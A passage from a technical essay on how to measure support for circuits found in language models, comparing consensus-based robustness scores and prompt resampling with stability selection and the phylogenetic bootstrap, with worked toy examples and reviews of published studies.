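Parekh states that the score measures agreement across settings, not causal correctness. It therefore addresses robustness, one of the three questions about support. It cannot show whether an edge would recur with new data, because the data never vary. Any peculiarity of the prompt is already in the graph before pruning starts, so it can remain at every setting.

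The invented verb-agreement scores from earlier show that an inclusion frequency can depend entirely on the prompt. If an analyst has only the "book" prompt and prunes at cutoffs of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, head B's effect of −0.30 exceeds all three in magnitude, so its inclusion frequency is 100%. With only the "key" prompt, its effect is −0.02, which is below every cutoff, so the frequency is 0%. Parekh reports how results differ between prompts (the core ranged from 625 to 1,288 edges), but does so separately and does not include this variation in s(*e*).

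Even as a measure of robustness, the score depends on which settings the analyst lists. An edge that survives two settings out of three scores 0.67. Adding seven loose settings that it survives raises the score to 0.90, and adding seven tight ones that it fails lowers it to 0.20, though the network is unchanged. Parekh's core had 625 edges with the original three thresholds, 887 with a slightly different set of three, and 6,917 with the tightest of the original three removed. The list also left out the choice of feature dictionary (the set of learned features used to build the graph), which Parekh names as a source of arbitrariness but leaves for future work.

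Like a strict consensus tree, the core can also only shrink as the collection grows. The grid of 25 settings includes the original three, and adding the other 22 cut the core from 625 edges to 180. Parekh resampled the 25 settings and got a 95% interval of 180 to 265 edges. The lower bound equals the estimate because leaving out settings can add edges to the core but never remove them.

### Stability selection and its guarantee

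Parekh cites a statistical method with a similar score and a much stronger justification. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) addresses the problem of choosing a few relevant variables from thousands. One of its data sets records the activity of 4,088 genes in each of 115 samples of a bacterium, and the task is to find the genes that affect vitamin B2 production. A standard tool is the lasso, a form of regression that sets most variables' coefficients to exactly zero and so selects the rest. Its penalty setting determines how many it selects.

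Meinshausen and Bühlmann draw a random half of the samples, run the lasso on it, and repeat this about 100 times. They keep each variable whose inclusion frequency reaches a cutoff π. To test the method, they shuffled the values of all but six genes, so the shuffled genes could only be noise. An ordinary lasso, with its penalty set by cross-validation, selected 14 shuffled genes. Ranking genes by inclusion frequency put four of the six unshuffled genes ahead of all the shuffled ones.

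They also proved a bound on the number of errors. Let *p* be the number of variables, *q* the average number selected from a half-sample, and *V* the number of noise variables that the method ends up keeping. For a cutoff above one half,

$$E(V)\le\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

With 4,088 genes, a cutoff of 0.9 and an average of 57 genes selected, the expected number of false selections is at most about one.

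The square in the formula comes from splitting the data in two. If the lasso treats all noise variables alike and does no worse than random guessing, each one has at most a *q*/*p* chance of selection from a random half. The two halves share no samples, so the chance of selection from both is at most (*q*/*p*)². A variable selected in a share π of all half-samples must be selected in both halves in at least a share 2π − 1 of the splits. The chance that a noise variable reaches the cutoff is then at most (*q*/*p*)²/(2π − 1), and summing over at most *p* noise variables gives the bound.

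This argument fails when the runs are different prunings of one graph. A noise edge with a 5% chance of selection in one run has a 0.25% chance of selection in both if the runs use independent halves of the data. If the runs are instead a tight and a loose pruning of the same graph, any edge that survives the tight one also survives the loose one, so an edge with a 5% chance of surviving the tight one has a 5% chance of surviving both. Later work relaxed the other assumptions but kept the random subsamples. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that Shah and Samworth's bounds do not need noise variables to be alike or the method to beat guessing. Their variant, from *Variable selection with error control* (2011), still draws pairs of non-overlapping subsamples.

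Parekh does not claim the guarantee, and chooses the cutoff by weighing circuit size against influence retained. The score comes with no error control, though a reader who sees "stability" and a citation to Meinshausen and Bühlmann may assume otherwise. Researchers would have to resample the prompts to get that control.

The two methods also treat settings in opposite ways. Meinshausen and Bühlmann vary the lasso's penalty too, but they keep a variable if its frequency reaches the cutoff at *any* penalty in the range. With the cutoff fixed, testing more penalties can add variables to their selection but never remove any. It also raises *q*, which weakens the bound.

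### Sensitivity analysis in phylogenetics

Biologists have already argued about measuring support by varying the settings of an analysis. Parsimony needs a cost for each kind of DNA change, usually transitions (swaps between A and G or between C and T), transversions (all other swaps) and indels (insertions or deletions). In 1995 the biologist Ward Wheeler proposed running the analysis with many ratios of these costs and treating a clade as well supported if it appeared under most of them. This method, called sensitivity analysis, is very close to CIRCUS apart from the subject matter.

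Grant and Kluge (2003), in *Data exploration in phylogenetic inference*, objected that such a score does not measure evidence. A clade backed by 15 transitions, 15 transversions and 15 indels would score no higher than one backed by a single change of each kind. A clade backed by many transitions and contradicted by nothing would disappear whenever transitions are given zero weight. The same objection applies to s(*e*), since an edge scores 1 whether it barely exceeds the strictest cutoff or exceeds it a hundredfold.

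They also argued that the method fails if biologists apply it thoroughly. For all but the simplest data sets, every possible tree may be the best one under some set of costs. Without a principled limit on the costs, a full search would leave no clade supported, so finding a supported clade would only show that the search was incomplete. This is the same problem as the shrinking strict consensus, and it is arguably worse for circuits because a tight enough threshold removes every edge.

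Grant and Kluge's remaining objection was that assumptions are not evidence, so an assumption should be judged by whether it is valid, not by how the results change when the analyst replaces it. They went on to conclude that equal costs are the only defensible choice, which is much more contentious. Sensitivity analysis survived their criticism. Giribet and Wheeler (2007) replied in *The case for sensitivity*, and Sharma, Vahtera and colleagues (2010), in *Running WILD*, still considered robustness to such settings a possible goal of an analysis.

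Averaging over pruning thresholds is even harder to justify than averaging over cost ratios. A cost ratio reflects a belief about how DNA changes, and because that belief could be wrong, a biologist might reasonably average over several ratios. A pruning threshold only determines how much detail the circuit includes, so there is no true threshold to be uncertain about, and an average over thresholds has no clear meaning. Varying the settings can still show which choice a result depends on, but the analyst should then report that choice and its effect instead of a percentage.

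### Two toy circuits

Even when the runs differ in an informative way, for example because each uses new prompts, a consensus of circuits can be wrong, as two small examples show.

In the first case, any one of three heads, A, B or C, can perform the task. Three runs each find a different head, so each head has an inclusion frequency of one third. The strict and majority-rule consensus circuits are therefore both empty, even though every run found a working circuit.

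Methods that look for the smallest faithful circuit are prone to this problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes such interchangeable edges as an OR gate, and proves that the smallest fully faithful circuit contains just one edge from each OR gate. Since any of them would do, the choice of which edge to keep is arbitrary.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in GPT-2. The researchers searched for circuits that perform indirect object identification with every other edge set to zero, and penalised the search for reusing edges from a circuit it had already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each reached 100% accuracy but shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Deleting either one reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance for two names, so an analyst who had found only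 one could reasonably have called it *the* circuit. Across 20 such circuits, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. Because the search was designed to avoid overlap, this shows that very different circuits exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary repeated runs would differ so much.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention a partial remedy, counting how often *at least one* member of a group is selected. In the toy example, the group of A, B and C would score 100%. But the analyst has to know which heads belong together, and the individual frequencies don't show that.

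In the second example, the behaviour needs any two of the heads A, B and C. The runs return the circuits AB, BC and AC. No head is in all three circuits, so the strict consensus is empty. Each head is in two of the three, so the majority-rule circuit is ABC, which no run returned.

The majority-rule tree can also differ from every tree in its collection, but its splits are always compatible, so they form a tree. Consensus circuits have no equivalent guarantee. ABC has the smallest total distance to the three circuits that the runs found, but it is untested and has one more head than the behaviour needs.

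Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, came close to checking for both patterns in real models. The questions took two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Overwriting 12 chosen neurons with their activity from a question about the first step alone often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. Of 28 cases where overwriting all 12 changed the preferred answer, 17 had two subsets with no neuron in common that could each change it alone, as in the first toy example. In the other 11, every two successful subsets overlapped, as AB, BC and AC do, although this would also happen if all the successful subsets shared a single neuron. A subset that is sufficient to change an answer is not necessarily sufficient to produce it.

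A consensus circuit can do nothing even when every run contains all of its components. For example, if head A works only when paired with any one of B, C or D, the runs may find AB, AC and AD. Both rules then return A alone, with a frequency of 100%.

### Testing the consensus as a circuit

Something like this last case seems to happen in practice. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits from five language models of increasing size, for a task in which the model has to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. They used five sets of inputs, four of which contained only words within a certain frequency range. The inputs varied while each model's pruning threshold stayed fixed, so this collection of circuits does contain information about new data. They then ran the edges common to all five conditions as a circuit. In the smallest model, this strict consensus kept 71% of the full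 circuits' accuracy. The share fell with each increase in model size, to 67%, 53%, 45% and 14%.

The majority rule did far better. In the four larger models, adding the edges found in three or four of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict consensus and the full circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues think larger models have more redundant routes, so repeated searches pick different ones and fewer edges turn up every time. They also found that the majority-rule circuit worked well on a verb-agreement task. But they had to run both consensus circuits to learn that one would work and the other would mostly fail, because they could not have predicted this from the inclusion frequencies alone.

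A consensus circuit therefore needs its own faithfulness test, however well the circuits that went into it scored. Parekh's core has not had one, since *CIRCUS* leaves running the model with only the consensus edges to future work. The test also has to remove every edge outside the circuit. Many studies instead keep all the outgoing edges of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the strict consensus in their largest model, accuracy rose from 12% to about 97%.

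## What a bootstrap percentage means

The bootstrap percentage, the number biologists most often write beside a branch, is calculated by varying the data while keeping the analyst's settings fixed, the reverse of what Parekh did with circuits. Felsenstein (1985), in *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies*, adapted the method from the bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron had published in 1979 as a general way to estimate how much a result would vary from sample to sample. The procedure is simple and uncontroversial, but biologists and statisticians have argued for decades about how to interpret the percentage.

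### Felsenstein's procedure on malaria parasites

*Bootstrap confidence levels for phylogenetic trees* (Efron, Halloran and Holmes, 1996) works through the procedure on RNA genes from 11 species of *Plasmodium*, the malaria parasite. The main analysis uses only the 221 sites where the species differ and leaves out the 1,399 where they are identical. It builds the tree with a deliberately crude distance method, which joins the two most similar species, then the next closest pair, and so on. Species 9 and 10 joined first.

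To bootstrap this tree, the computer picks one of the 221 sites at random, copies it into a new alignment, and repeats this until the new alignment also has 221 sites. Each pick is from all 221 sites, so the first column might be site 17, the second site 209 and the third site 17 again. On average, about 37% of the original sites don't appear in the new alignment, and some others appear several times. The computer then builds a tree from the new alignment by the same method it used for the original tree.

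Efron and colleagues repeated this 200 times. Species 9 and 10 formed a clade in 193 of the 200 trees, so that clade's bootstrap support is 96.5%. Species 7 to 10 formed a clade in 199 trees, which gives 99.5% support. The branching within this group differed among those 199 trees, but support depends only on whether the four species form a clade.

Biologists resample sites because they want to know how much the tree would vary across many alignments from the same evolutionary process, but they have only one. If the sites are independent draws from a large pool, each kind of column should be about as common in the alignment as in the pool, so drawing from the alignment is a reasonable substitute for drawing from the pool. The sites need not all evolve in the same way, because the pool can be a mixture.

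Felsenstein proposed summarising the replicates with a majority-rule consensus tree and treating a clade as statistically significant if its support is at least 95%. His example used nine anatomical characters of ten fossil horses. Parsimony gave ten equally good trees, and four clades appeared in all ten (the strict consensus). In 50 bootstrap replicates, one of these clades appeared 47 times and the other three only about two-thirds of the time. A clade's presence in all the best trees for the original data was therefore a poor guide to how often it would appear in trees from resampled data.

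Some of the error in a bootstrap percentage comes from the random draws. With 200 replicates, a support of 96.5% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Simmons and Norton (2014) cite a calculation by Hedges that 1,825 replicates are needed to get within one point of a support of 95%, although most biologists run between 100 and 1,000. Running more replicates reduces this error but not the uncertainty from having only 221 sites.

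### Three readings

People have interpreted a support of 96.5% in at least three ways. The first is repeatability, the probability that a new sample of 221 sites from the same source would give the clade again. The second is the probability that the clade is in the true tree. The third treats one minus the support, here 3.5%, as a p-value, the probability of getting evidence at least this strong if the clade were not in the true tree.

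We can test all three on a toy version of the problem. Suppose there are only two candidate trees, one with the clade and one without it, and each data set reduces to a single score *x*. A positive score selects the tree with the clade, and a negative score selects the other. Scores from the same source follow a bell curve around a true value μ, with a standard deviation of 1, and the clade is real if μ is positive. The scores of bootstrap replicates follow a bell curve of the same width centred on *x*, so the support is the share of replicates with positive scores, written Φ(*x*).

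If μ is 1, the clade's repeatability is 84%, meaning that 84% of new data sets would give the clade. But the biologist has only one data set, and the bootstrap support depends on which one it is. One data set in ten gives support of about 99% or more, and one in ten gives about 39% or less. On average the support is 76%, slightly below the repeatability.

Hillis and Bull (1993), in *An Empirical-Test of Bootstrapping as a Method for Assessing Confidence*, found the same imprecision in more realistic conditions. They used computer simulations and a phylogeny generated in the laboratory, so they knew the true trees, and they inferred trees from the data by parsimony. Bootstrap support was unbiased except when the true repeatability was close to 100%, but it was so imprecise that they called it "virtually useless" as a measure of repeatability.

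Felsenstein's own interpretation of the bootstrap was close to repeatability. He wrote that it gives a confidence interval for the tree that the tree-building method would produce from repeated sampling of many characters, which may not be the true tree. If the method tends towards the wrong tree as data accumulate, the bootstrap does not correct for this, and a false clade can get high support.

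Holmes (2003), in *Bootstrapping Phylogenetic Trees*, suggests a more modest interpretation based on how biologists use the number. Biologists resample to see whether a small, plausible change in the data would make the clade disappear. Whether it would disappear depends on the data set in hand, so the imprecision that Hillis and Bull found matters less.

### Where the 70% rule comes from

Hillis and Bull's best-known result concerns accuracy, not repeatability. They counted how often clades with a given level of support were real, and found that clades with support of 70% or more usually had at least a 95% probability of being real. The common rule that 70% is strong support comes from this result.

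The result held only when rates of change were equal across the tree, the tree was symmetric, and no more than 20% of the characters changed along an internal branch. Hillis and Bull thought these conditions were typical of most analyses. When characters changed so fast that the data approached randomness, or when some lineages changed much faster than others, support above 50% overstated the probability that a clade was real.

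The toy example shows why the same percentage can be too low in one setting and too high in another. Suppose half of the clades a biologist tests are real, and the signal is equally strong for all of them, so that the true value is μ for real clades and −μ for false ones. Support of 70% corresponds to a score of 0.52. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a clade with score *x* is real is then

$$P(\text{real}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\mu x}}$$

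| Strength of signal, μ | New data sets that give the right tree | Probability that a clade with 70% support is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 63% |
| 1 | 84% | 74% |
| 2 | 98% | 89% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 96% |

When the signal is strong, a score of 0.52 is unlikely for any clade, but much more unlikely for a false one. With μ at 3, it is about 2.5 standard deviations from the centre for real clades and 3.5 for false ones. Low support, by contrast, overstates the chance that a clade is real. At the same signal strength, a clade with 30% support has only a 4% chance of being real. *An Evolving View of Phylogenetic Support* (Simon, 2020) describes this pattern in Hillis and Bull's simulations, where high support understated accuracy and low support overstated it.

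The 70% rule was therefore established only for the trees Hillis and Bull simulated. Simon also notes that their cutoff became a rule of thumb even though it is specific to the examples they examined. Some biologists now apply it to procedures that Hillis and Bull never tested. For example, *The structural history of Eukarya* counts nodes with support of 70% or more as "strongly supported", but its replicates come from randomly removing pairwise relationships from a matrix of distances between proteomes, not from resampling sites.

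### Support as a p-value

Felsenstein and Kishino replied to Hillis and Bull in 1993. According to Simon, they said that bootstrap support was never meant to be interpreted as accuracy, and that one minus the support is a p-value for the hypothesis that the clade is absent.

This reply resolves much of the complaint. A clade with 70% support would have a p-value of 0.30, which does not mean that there is a 30% chance the clade is false. In the table above, that chance ranges from 4% to 37%. Any correct p-value would show the same mismatch, so the mismatch alone doesn't prove that the bootstrap is faulty. But most readers want to know whether the clade is real, and they can't learn that from a p-value. Holmes points out that this requires further information.

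Efron and colleagues also explain the supposed bias by noting that the data vary around the truth and the bootstrap replicates vary around the data, so the replicates are typically further from the truth than the data are. In the toy example with μ at 1, a data set gives the right tree 84% of the time, and a bootstrap replicate of it does so only 76% of the time. The bootstrap relies on the replicates differing from the original estimate much as the original estimate differs from the truth. Critics who took this sort of gap for a downward bias were comparing the replicates directly with the truth, which counts the sampling error twice.

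If every value of μ was equally plausible before the biologist saw the data, the probability that the clade is real is exactly Φ(*x*), which equals its bootstrap support. Under that assumption, 70% support means a 70% probability that the clade is real, so the support isn't always too low.

### When the boundary between trees is curved

The p-value reading is exact only if the boundary between data that favour the clade and data that don't is straight. Efron and colleagues show this with a model in which the data are two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the observed values are 4.5 and 0. In one case, the clade is absent if the true value of the first number is 3 or less, so the boundary is a straight line. In the other, the clade is absent if the true values lie inside a circle of radius 3 around the origin. In both cases, the boundary point nearest the observed values is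 (3, 0), which is 1.5 away.

Bootstrap support is the share of replicates around the observed point that stay on the clade's side of the boundary. A conventional test instead assumes the truth is at (3, 0), the nearest point where the clade is absent. Its confidence level is the share of new data sets generated from that point that would fall less far into the clade's side than the observed data did.

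| Boundary | Bootstrap support | Test-based level |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Curved | 0.949 | 0.914 |

With a straight boundary, both calculations measure the same distance along the same line. A circle covers less of the plane than the area to the left of the line, so fewer replicates cross into it and the support rises to 0.949. The test-based level falls because more of the plane lies at least 1.5 outside the circle than at least 1.5 to the right of the line. The proper p-value is 0.086, whereas one minus the support is 0.051. If the boundary curves the other way, the support is too low instead.

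Efron and colleagues used a second round of resampling to estimate the effect of the boundaries, which nobody can draw for a real tree. They took seven replicates in which species 9 and 10 were not a clade and mixed each one with the original data until the clade was about to disappear. They then drew 400 new replicates from each of these borderline mixtures. If the boundary were straight, the clade would appear in about half of the new replicates. It appeared in 54%, which indicates that the boundary curves away from the data, as the circle does.

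The correction lowers the level for the clade of species 9 and 10 from 0.965 to 0.942. Doubt about the clade therefore rises from 3.5% to 5.8%, and the clade no longer passes Felsenstein's 95% threshold. The correction raises the levels for other clades, such as the one containing every species except the lizard parasite, which goes from 0.775 to 0.875. With a better tree-building method and the complete sequences, a doubtful clade of species 7 and 8 goes from 0.609 to 0.662. The correction takes about 20 times as much computing as the ordinary bootstrap.

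### Why trees strain bootstrap theory

The bootstrap is best justified for estimates that change smoothly with the data. For example, Efron and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.616 between two of the malaria species, and the correlations in 200 bootstrap replicates had a standard deviation of 0.052. They could take 0.052 as the standard error because a slightly different alignment gives a slightly different correlation. A topology, by contrast, stays the same over a wide range of possible alignments and then changes abruptly.

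Holmes gives an example with four taxa and 60 sites. Parsimony finds a single best tree, with 43 changes, and the support for its internal branch is 57%. After one letter in the alignment is changed, three trees tie for best at 43 changes, and the three possible pairings of taxa get 34%, 34% and 33%. The bootstrap reveals this tie, which a biologist who saw only one best tree would miss. But there is no halfway point between two topologies, so the biologist cannot calculate an average tree and a standard error, as they could for a correlation.

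Efron and colleagues dealt with this by studying the boundaries between topologies. As the number of sites *n* increases, sampling error shrinks, and a curved boundary looks straighter at that smaller scale. They concluded that the support is first-order correct, meaning that the gap between it and the test-based level shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so for long sequences the support is approximately a p-value.

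Susko (2009), in *Bootstrap support is not first-order correct*, showed that this conclusion is wrong for trees built by maximum likelihood, and that similar results hold for neighbour joining, a distance method. The problem arises mostly because at least three trees meet at a boundary. When an internal branch shrinks to zero length, the result is a polytomy, which can be resolved in three ways, only one of which contains the clade in question. Adding sites is like magnifying the boundary. Magnification would make a smooth curve look straight, but it does not change the shape of a junction of three regions, so the problem remains.

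In Susko's examples, the error usually makes the support conservative, so a clade that is absent from the true tree gets at least 95% support less than 5% of the time. The number of close alternatives also varies within a tree. Holmes calculates that there are 15 nearby branching orders when two adjacent internal branches are both very short, compared with three when only one is. Two clades with the same support may therefore have had quite different numbers of close alternatives.

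All of this assumes that the biologist chose the clade before looking at the tree, which is rare. Felsenstein recognized this problem and noted that 20 tests at the 95% level would produce one false positive on average, but he didn't correct for it because the tests are correlated in ways that are hard to work out. He also warned that two clades with 95% support each might warrant only 90% confidence that both are real.

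Bootstrap support can be too low or too high, depending on whether the split was chosen before the tree was estimated. In *First-order correct bootstrap support adjustments for splits that allow hypothesis testing*, Susko (2010) developed corrections that turn support into a proper p-value. The corrections always raised support for splits chosen in advance, but often lowered it for splits that were of interest only because they were in the estimated tree. Most published percentages are for splits of the second kind, so they cannot safely be assumed to be conservative.

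### The rule of three

Felsenstein also worked out how much evidence a clade needs to reach 95% when nothing contradicts it. Suppose *k* of the *n* sites support the clade and no site conflicts with it. A replicate gives the clade if it includes at least one of those *k* sites. Each draw misses all of them with probability 1 − *k*/*n*, and there are *n* draws, so

$$\text{support}=1-\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{n}\approx 1-e^{-k}$$

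| Uncontradicted sites, *k* | Approximate support |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 98% |

Three sites are enough, whether the alignment has 20 sites or 20,000. The 63% for a single site is also the share of the original sites that an average replicate contains, according to *Phylogenomic subsampling and upsampling for efficient evolutionary analyses of big data* (2026).

Conflicting sites lower bootstrap percentages quickly. In the six-site ape alignment from the opening section, three sites support pairing human with chimpanzee, and the exact formula would give 98% if no site conflicted with them. But site 4 supports pairing human with gorilla. With that site included, 80% of replicates favour human with chimpanzee outright and another 11% are ties. If each tied replicate is split equally among its tied trees, the support is about 85%.

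The percentages also depend on the resampling scheme. Felsenstein considered analysing random halves of the data, as stability selection later did to select variables. A clade supported by one, two or three uncontradicted sites would then get about 50%, 75% or 88%, because each site has an even chance of being in a given half. The evidence is the same under both schemes, so at most one of the two sets of percentages could be the probability that the clade is true.

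Whether three sites *should* be convincing depends on how often sites support the wrong pairing. In Felsenstein's worst case, each site is equally likely to support any of the three possible pairings of three species. Three sites then all agree by chance one time in nine, and four sites one time in 27, so agreement among four sites is significant at the 95% level but agreement among three is not.

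In genomic epidemiology, the other extreme, researchers trace outbreaks by comparing pathogen genomes from different patients. These genomes are so similar that a single shared mutation is usually enough to define a clade with negligible uncertainty, according to De Maio, Ly-Trong and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing phylogenetic confidence at pandemic scales*. The bootstrap, which they call "excessively conservative" for this kind of data, gives such a clade only 63% support. The same formula is too generous in Felsenstein's worst case and too strict for virus genomes because it ignores how reliable the sites are.

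### Sites that are not independent

The formula also assumes that each site is a separate piece of evidence. If a biologist pasted three copies of an alignment end to end, a clade supported by one uncontradicted site would now have three, and its bootstrap support would rise from 63% to 95% without any new evidence.

Sites in real data can be correlated. Neighbouring sites tend to be inherited together, and some sites change together because they affect the same part of a molecule. Anatomical measurements are often more strongly correlated, since several measurements of the same skull may reflect a single change in its shape. Felsenstein gave the example of 50 characters that carry as much information as 30 independent ones. Resampling all 50 makes the result look too certain. Drawing only 30 characters for each replicate would be better, but the right number can't be known in advance. Felsenstein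 called correlation the most serious challenge to the use of the bootstrap, but set it aside for the rest of the paper. Efron and colleagues also assumed that sites were independent.

The usual remedy for known dependence is to resample whole groups, though this doesn't help with correlations that nobody has noticed. Felsenstein's horse data had nine characters, which could be recoded as 20 yes-or-no features. Following a suggestion by Walter Fitch, he recommended drawing nine times from the nine characters and keeping each character's features together. For sequences, Holmes recommends the block bootstrap, which draws runs of neighbouring sites about as long as the distance over which sites depend on one another.

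### Choosing a threshold

Berry and Gascuel (1996) treated choosing a threshold as a trade-off between including false clades and leaving out true ones. According to Simon, they argued that the majority-rule consensus of the replicates minimizes the combined probability of the two errors. Holder and colleagues' later argument for majority rule does not cover this case, because it requires the probability that each clade is real.

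In the toy example, 50% is the only level where the difference between support and probability doesn't matter. It corresponds to a score of zero, which is equally likely for real and false clades however strong the signal is. That may be why 50% is a sensible default when both kinds of error are equally bad, though Hillis and Bull's results for very unequal rates show that it isn't always safe.

If the two errors are not equally bad, the right threshold depends on the signal. If a false clade is nine times as bad as a missing one, a clade must again have a 90% chance of being real to be accepted. In the toy example, this requires support of 64% if μ is 3, 86% if μ is 1, and 99% if μ is 0.5. A fixed support cutoff such as 70% or 95% therefore corresponds to a different chance that the clade is real when the signal differs.

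### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent authors mostly reject the idea that a bootstrap percentage is the probability that a clade is true. De Maio and colleagues write that the bootstrap measures repeatability, not posterior probability. *Evolutionary Genetics Is the Backbone of Genomic Epidemiology in Fungal Pathogens* states that support "is not the probability that the clade is true" and that resampling sites ignores the linkage between them. *Phylogenomic subsampling and upsampling* describes the bootstrap as a check on how stable a clade is under sampling variation, which is close to Holmes's interpretation.

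Current debate is more about where the bootstrap is useful. For very large collections of similar genomes, it is slow and conservative, and a few taxa with uncertain positions can lower the support of many branches. Proposed replacements include the transfer bootstrap, which gives credit for near matches, and De Maio and colleagues' SPRTA, which compares alternative origins for a lineage.

Sharma and Kumar (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Confidence Limits for Phylogenomic Inference of Organismal Relationships*, make the opposite criticism, that bootstrap percentages can be too high. When hundreds of genes are joined into one alignment, sampling error almost vanishes, and nearly every clade, including some false ones, gets support close to 100%. In their alignment of 1,245 genes from 37 rodents, every clade had at least 95% support, although other kinds of analysis had failed to support four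 of them.

Sharma and Kumar drew 100 random subsets of about 18,000 sites each and bootstrapped each subset separately, resampling its sites until each replicate was as long as the full alignment. For one of the four disputed clades, about 44% of the subsets gave support of 95% or more, but over 30% gave 5% or less. They propose reporting the mean across subsets, which they call net bootstrap support. In simulations where genes had different histories, fewer than 1% of the false clades had net bootstrap support of 95% or more.

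They take the split among subsets as a sign that different parts of the genome support different trees. This is plausible for the rodents, but the subsets are random and each mixes sites from across the genome. A subset has 18,000 sites, compared with about 1.2 million in the full alignment, so it has much more sampling error. Subsets could therefore disagree about a weakly supported clade even if every gene had the same history. Net bootstrap support may reflect how repeatable the clade is in a much smaller data set more than it reflects conflict between genes.

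## Resampling prompts to test circuits and neuron labels

Felsenstein's procedure can be applied to circuits by resampling prompts instead of sites and repeating the whole circuit search on each new set. Méloux and colleagues, who have studied this most fully, conclude that circuits are too unstable to report without a measure of uncertainty. The evidence supports this conclusion, although some of their averages are easy to misread.

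### How much circuits change with the data

Méloux and colleagues used three standard tasks: indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the network must produce a year later than a given one. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of the Llama model tuned to follow instructions. They measured recurrence, which they call sampling variance, separately from robustness to the analyst's method.

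They first measured the effects of single edges in GPT-2 small. When they patched every edge exactly, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. With EAP, the fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Circuits depend on averages over many prompts, which reduces this noise. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. The remaining noise matters more when a selection rule turns averages into yes-or-no decisions. An edge whose average is 10% above the cutoff would be included in about 97% of circuits from new sets of 100 prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, that falls to 82%, and a circuit can have many such edges.

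For whole circuits, they generated 100 bootstrap data sets, ran EAP-IG on each and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They repeated this with new data sets from the same kind of source and with paraphrased prompts. A circuit's "error" is the share of prompts on which its answer differs from the full network's.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Edges shared, if circuits are equal in size | Mean error |
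|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 72% | 0.440 |
| New data sets | 0.790 | 88% | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% | 0.150 |

The first two rows average over eight pairings of model and task, but the third averages over five, because nobody paraphrased the agreement prompts. If we restrict all three rows to those five pairings, the Jaccard indices are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, and the errors are 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15. So paraphrases appeared to give lower error than new data sets almost entirely because their average left out the agreement task.

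The gap between the first two rows is odd, because two bootstrap replicates should differ about as much as two new data sets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that specific edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism changes less when the prompts shift. But new data sets have sampling noise too, so it seems more likely that the conditions differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, the mean error was 0.66 with bootstrap data sets and 0.15 with new ones, a far larger gap than resampling alone should cause. I wouldn't take the table as evidence that rewording prompts matters less than resampling them.

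Scores ranged widely around the average of 0.561, from 0.33 for the tuned Llama model on greater-than to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on agreement. The perfect score is less impressive because that circuit seems to have had only one edge. Some of the unstable circuits were also tiny, and they didn't work. When Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations of the method on indirect object identification in the tuned Llama model, they got circuits of 3 to 12 edges, all of which disagreed with the network on at least 69% of prompts. The instability of circuits that fail at the task is weak evidence about how stable working circuits are.

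They also report that the Llama models were less stable than GPT-2 small, but this can't be a general rule. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated circuit discovery with three sets of prompts in GPT-2 and in three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The overlap between circuits was 0.8 to 1.0 in all four models.

### How much circuits change with the method

With the prompts fixed, Méloux and colleagues compared each configuration's circuit with the most typical one. The lowest index for the tuned Llama model on the greater-than task was 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so this index means they shared three. The difference in size explains part of the low value, since the index would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one. On indirect object identification, two circuits of 9 and 6 edges shared one edge.

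The nearly disjoint greater-than circuits had almost the same error, 0.20 and 0.19, so we have no reason to prefer either based on error. We would expect this if several circuits fit equally well however much data there is (non-identifiability), but Méloux and colleagues caution that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability. Noise and approximation error can also cause instability.

The circuits found in GPT-2 small also depended on how the corrupted prompts were defined. When the corrupted inputs were clean inputs with random noise added, the circuits changed with the amount of noise, and their overlap was most erratic at a noise level of about 0.2.

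In another test, they varied the data and the method together and collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the circuits varied within a small part of the network. The most frequent edge was in 91.5% of the circuits, and about 42 edges were in more than half. These frequencies aren't bootstrap support, because they mix recurrence with robustness.

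Some of the instability is avoidable. Wu and colleagues traced part of it to the way EAP-IG averages gradients as the input moves in steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. EAP-IG gives each step equal weight, even if the signal on the edge hardly moved during that step. Their alternative, CEAP, weights each step's gradient $g_k$ by how far the signal $a$ moved:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

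Suppose the signal moves from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 2, and stays at 1 in the second, when the gradient is 0. The output changes by 2, and CEAP gives a score of 2. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 1 by the average gradient of 1, which gives a score of 1. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods in four models, using sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from a pool of about 10,000 and keeping templates separate. Circuits found by CEAP on different sets overlapped with one another at least as much as those found by EAP-IG.

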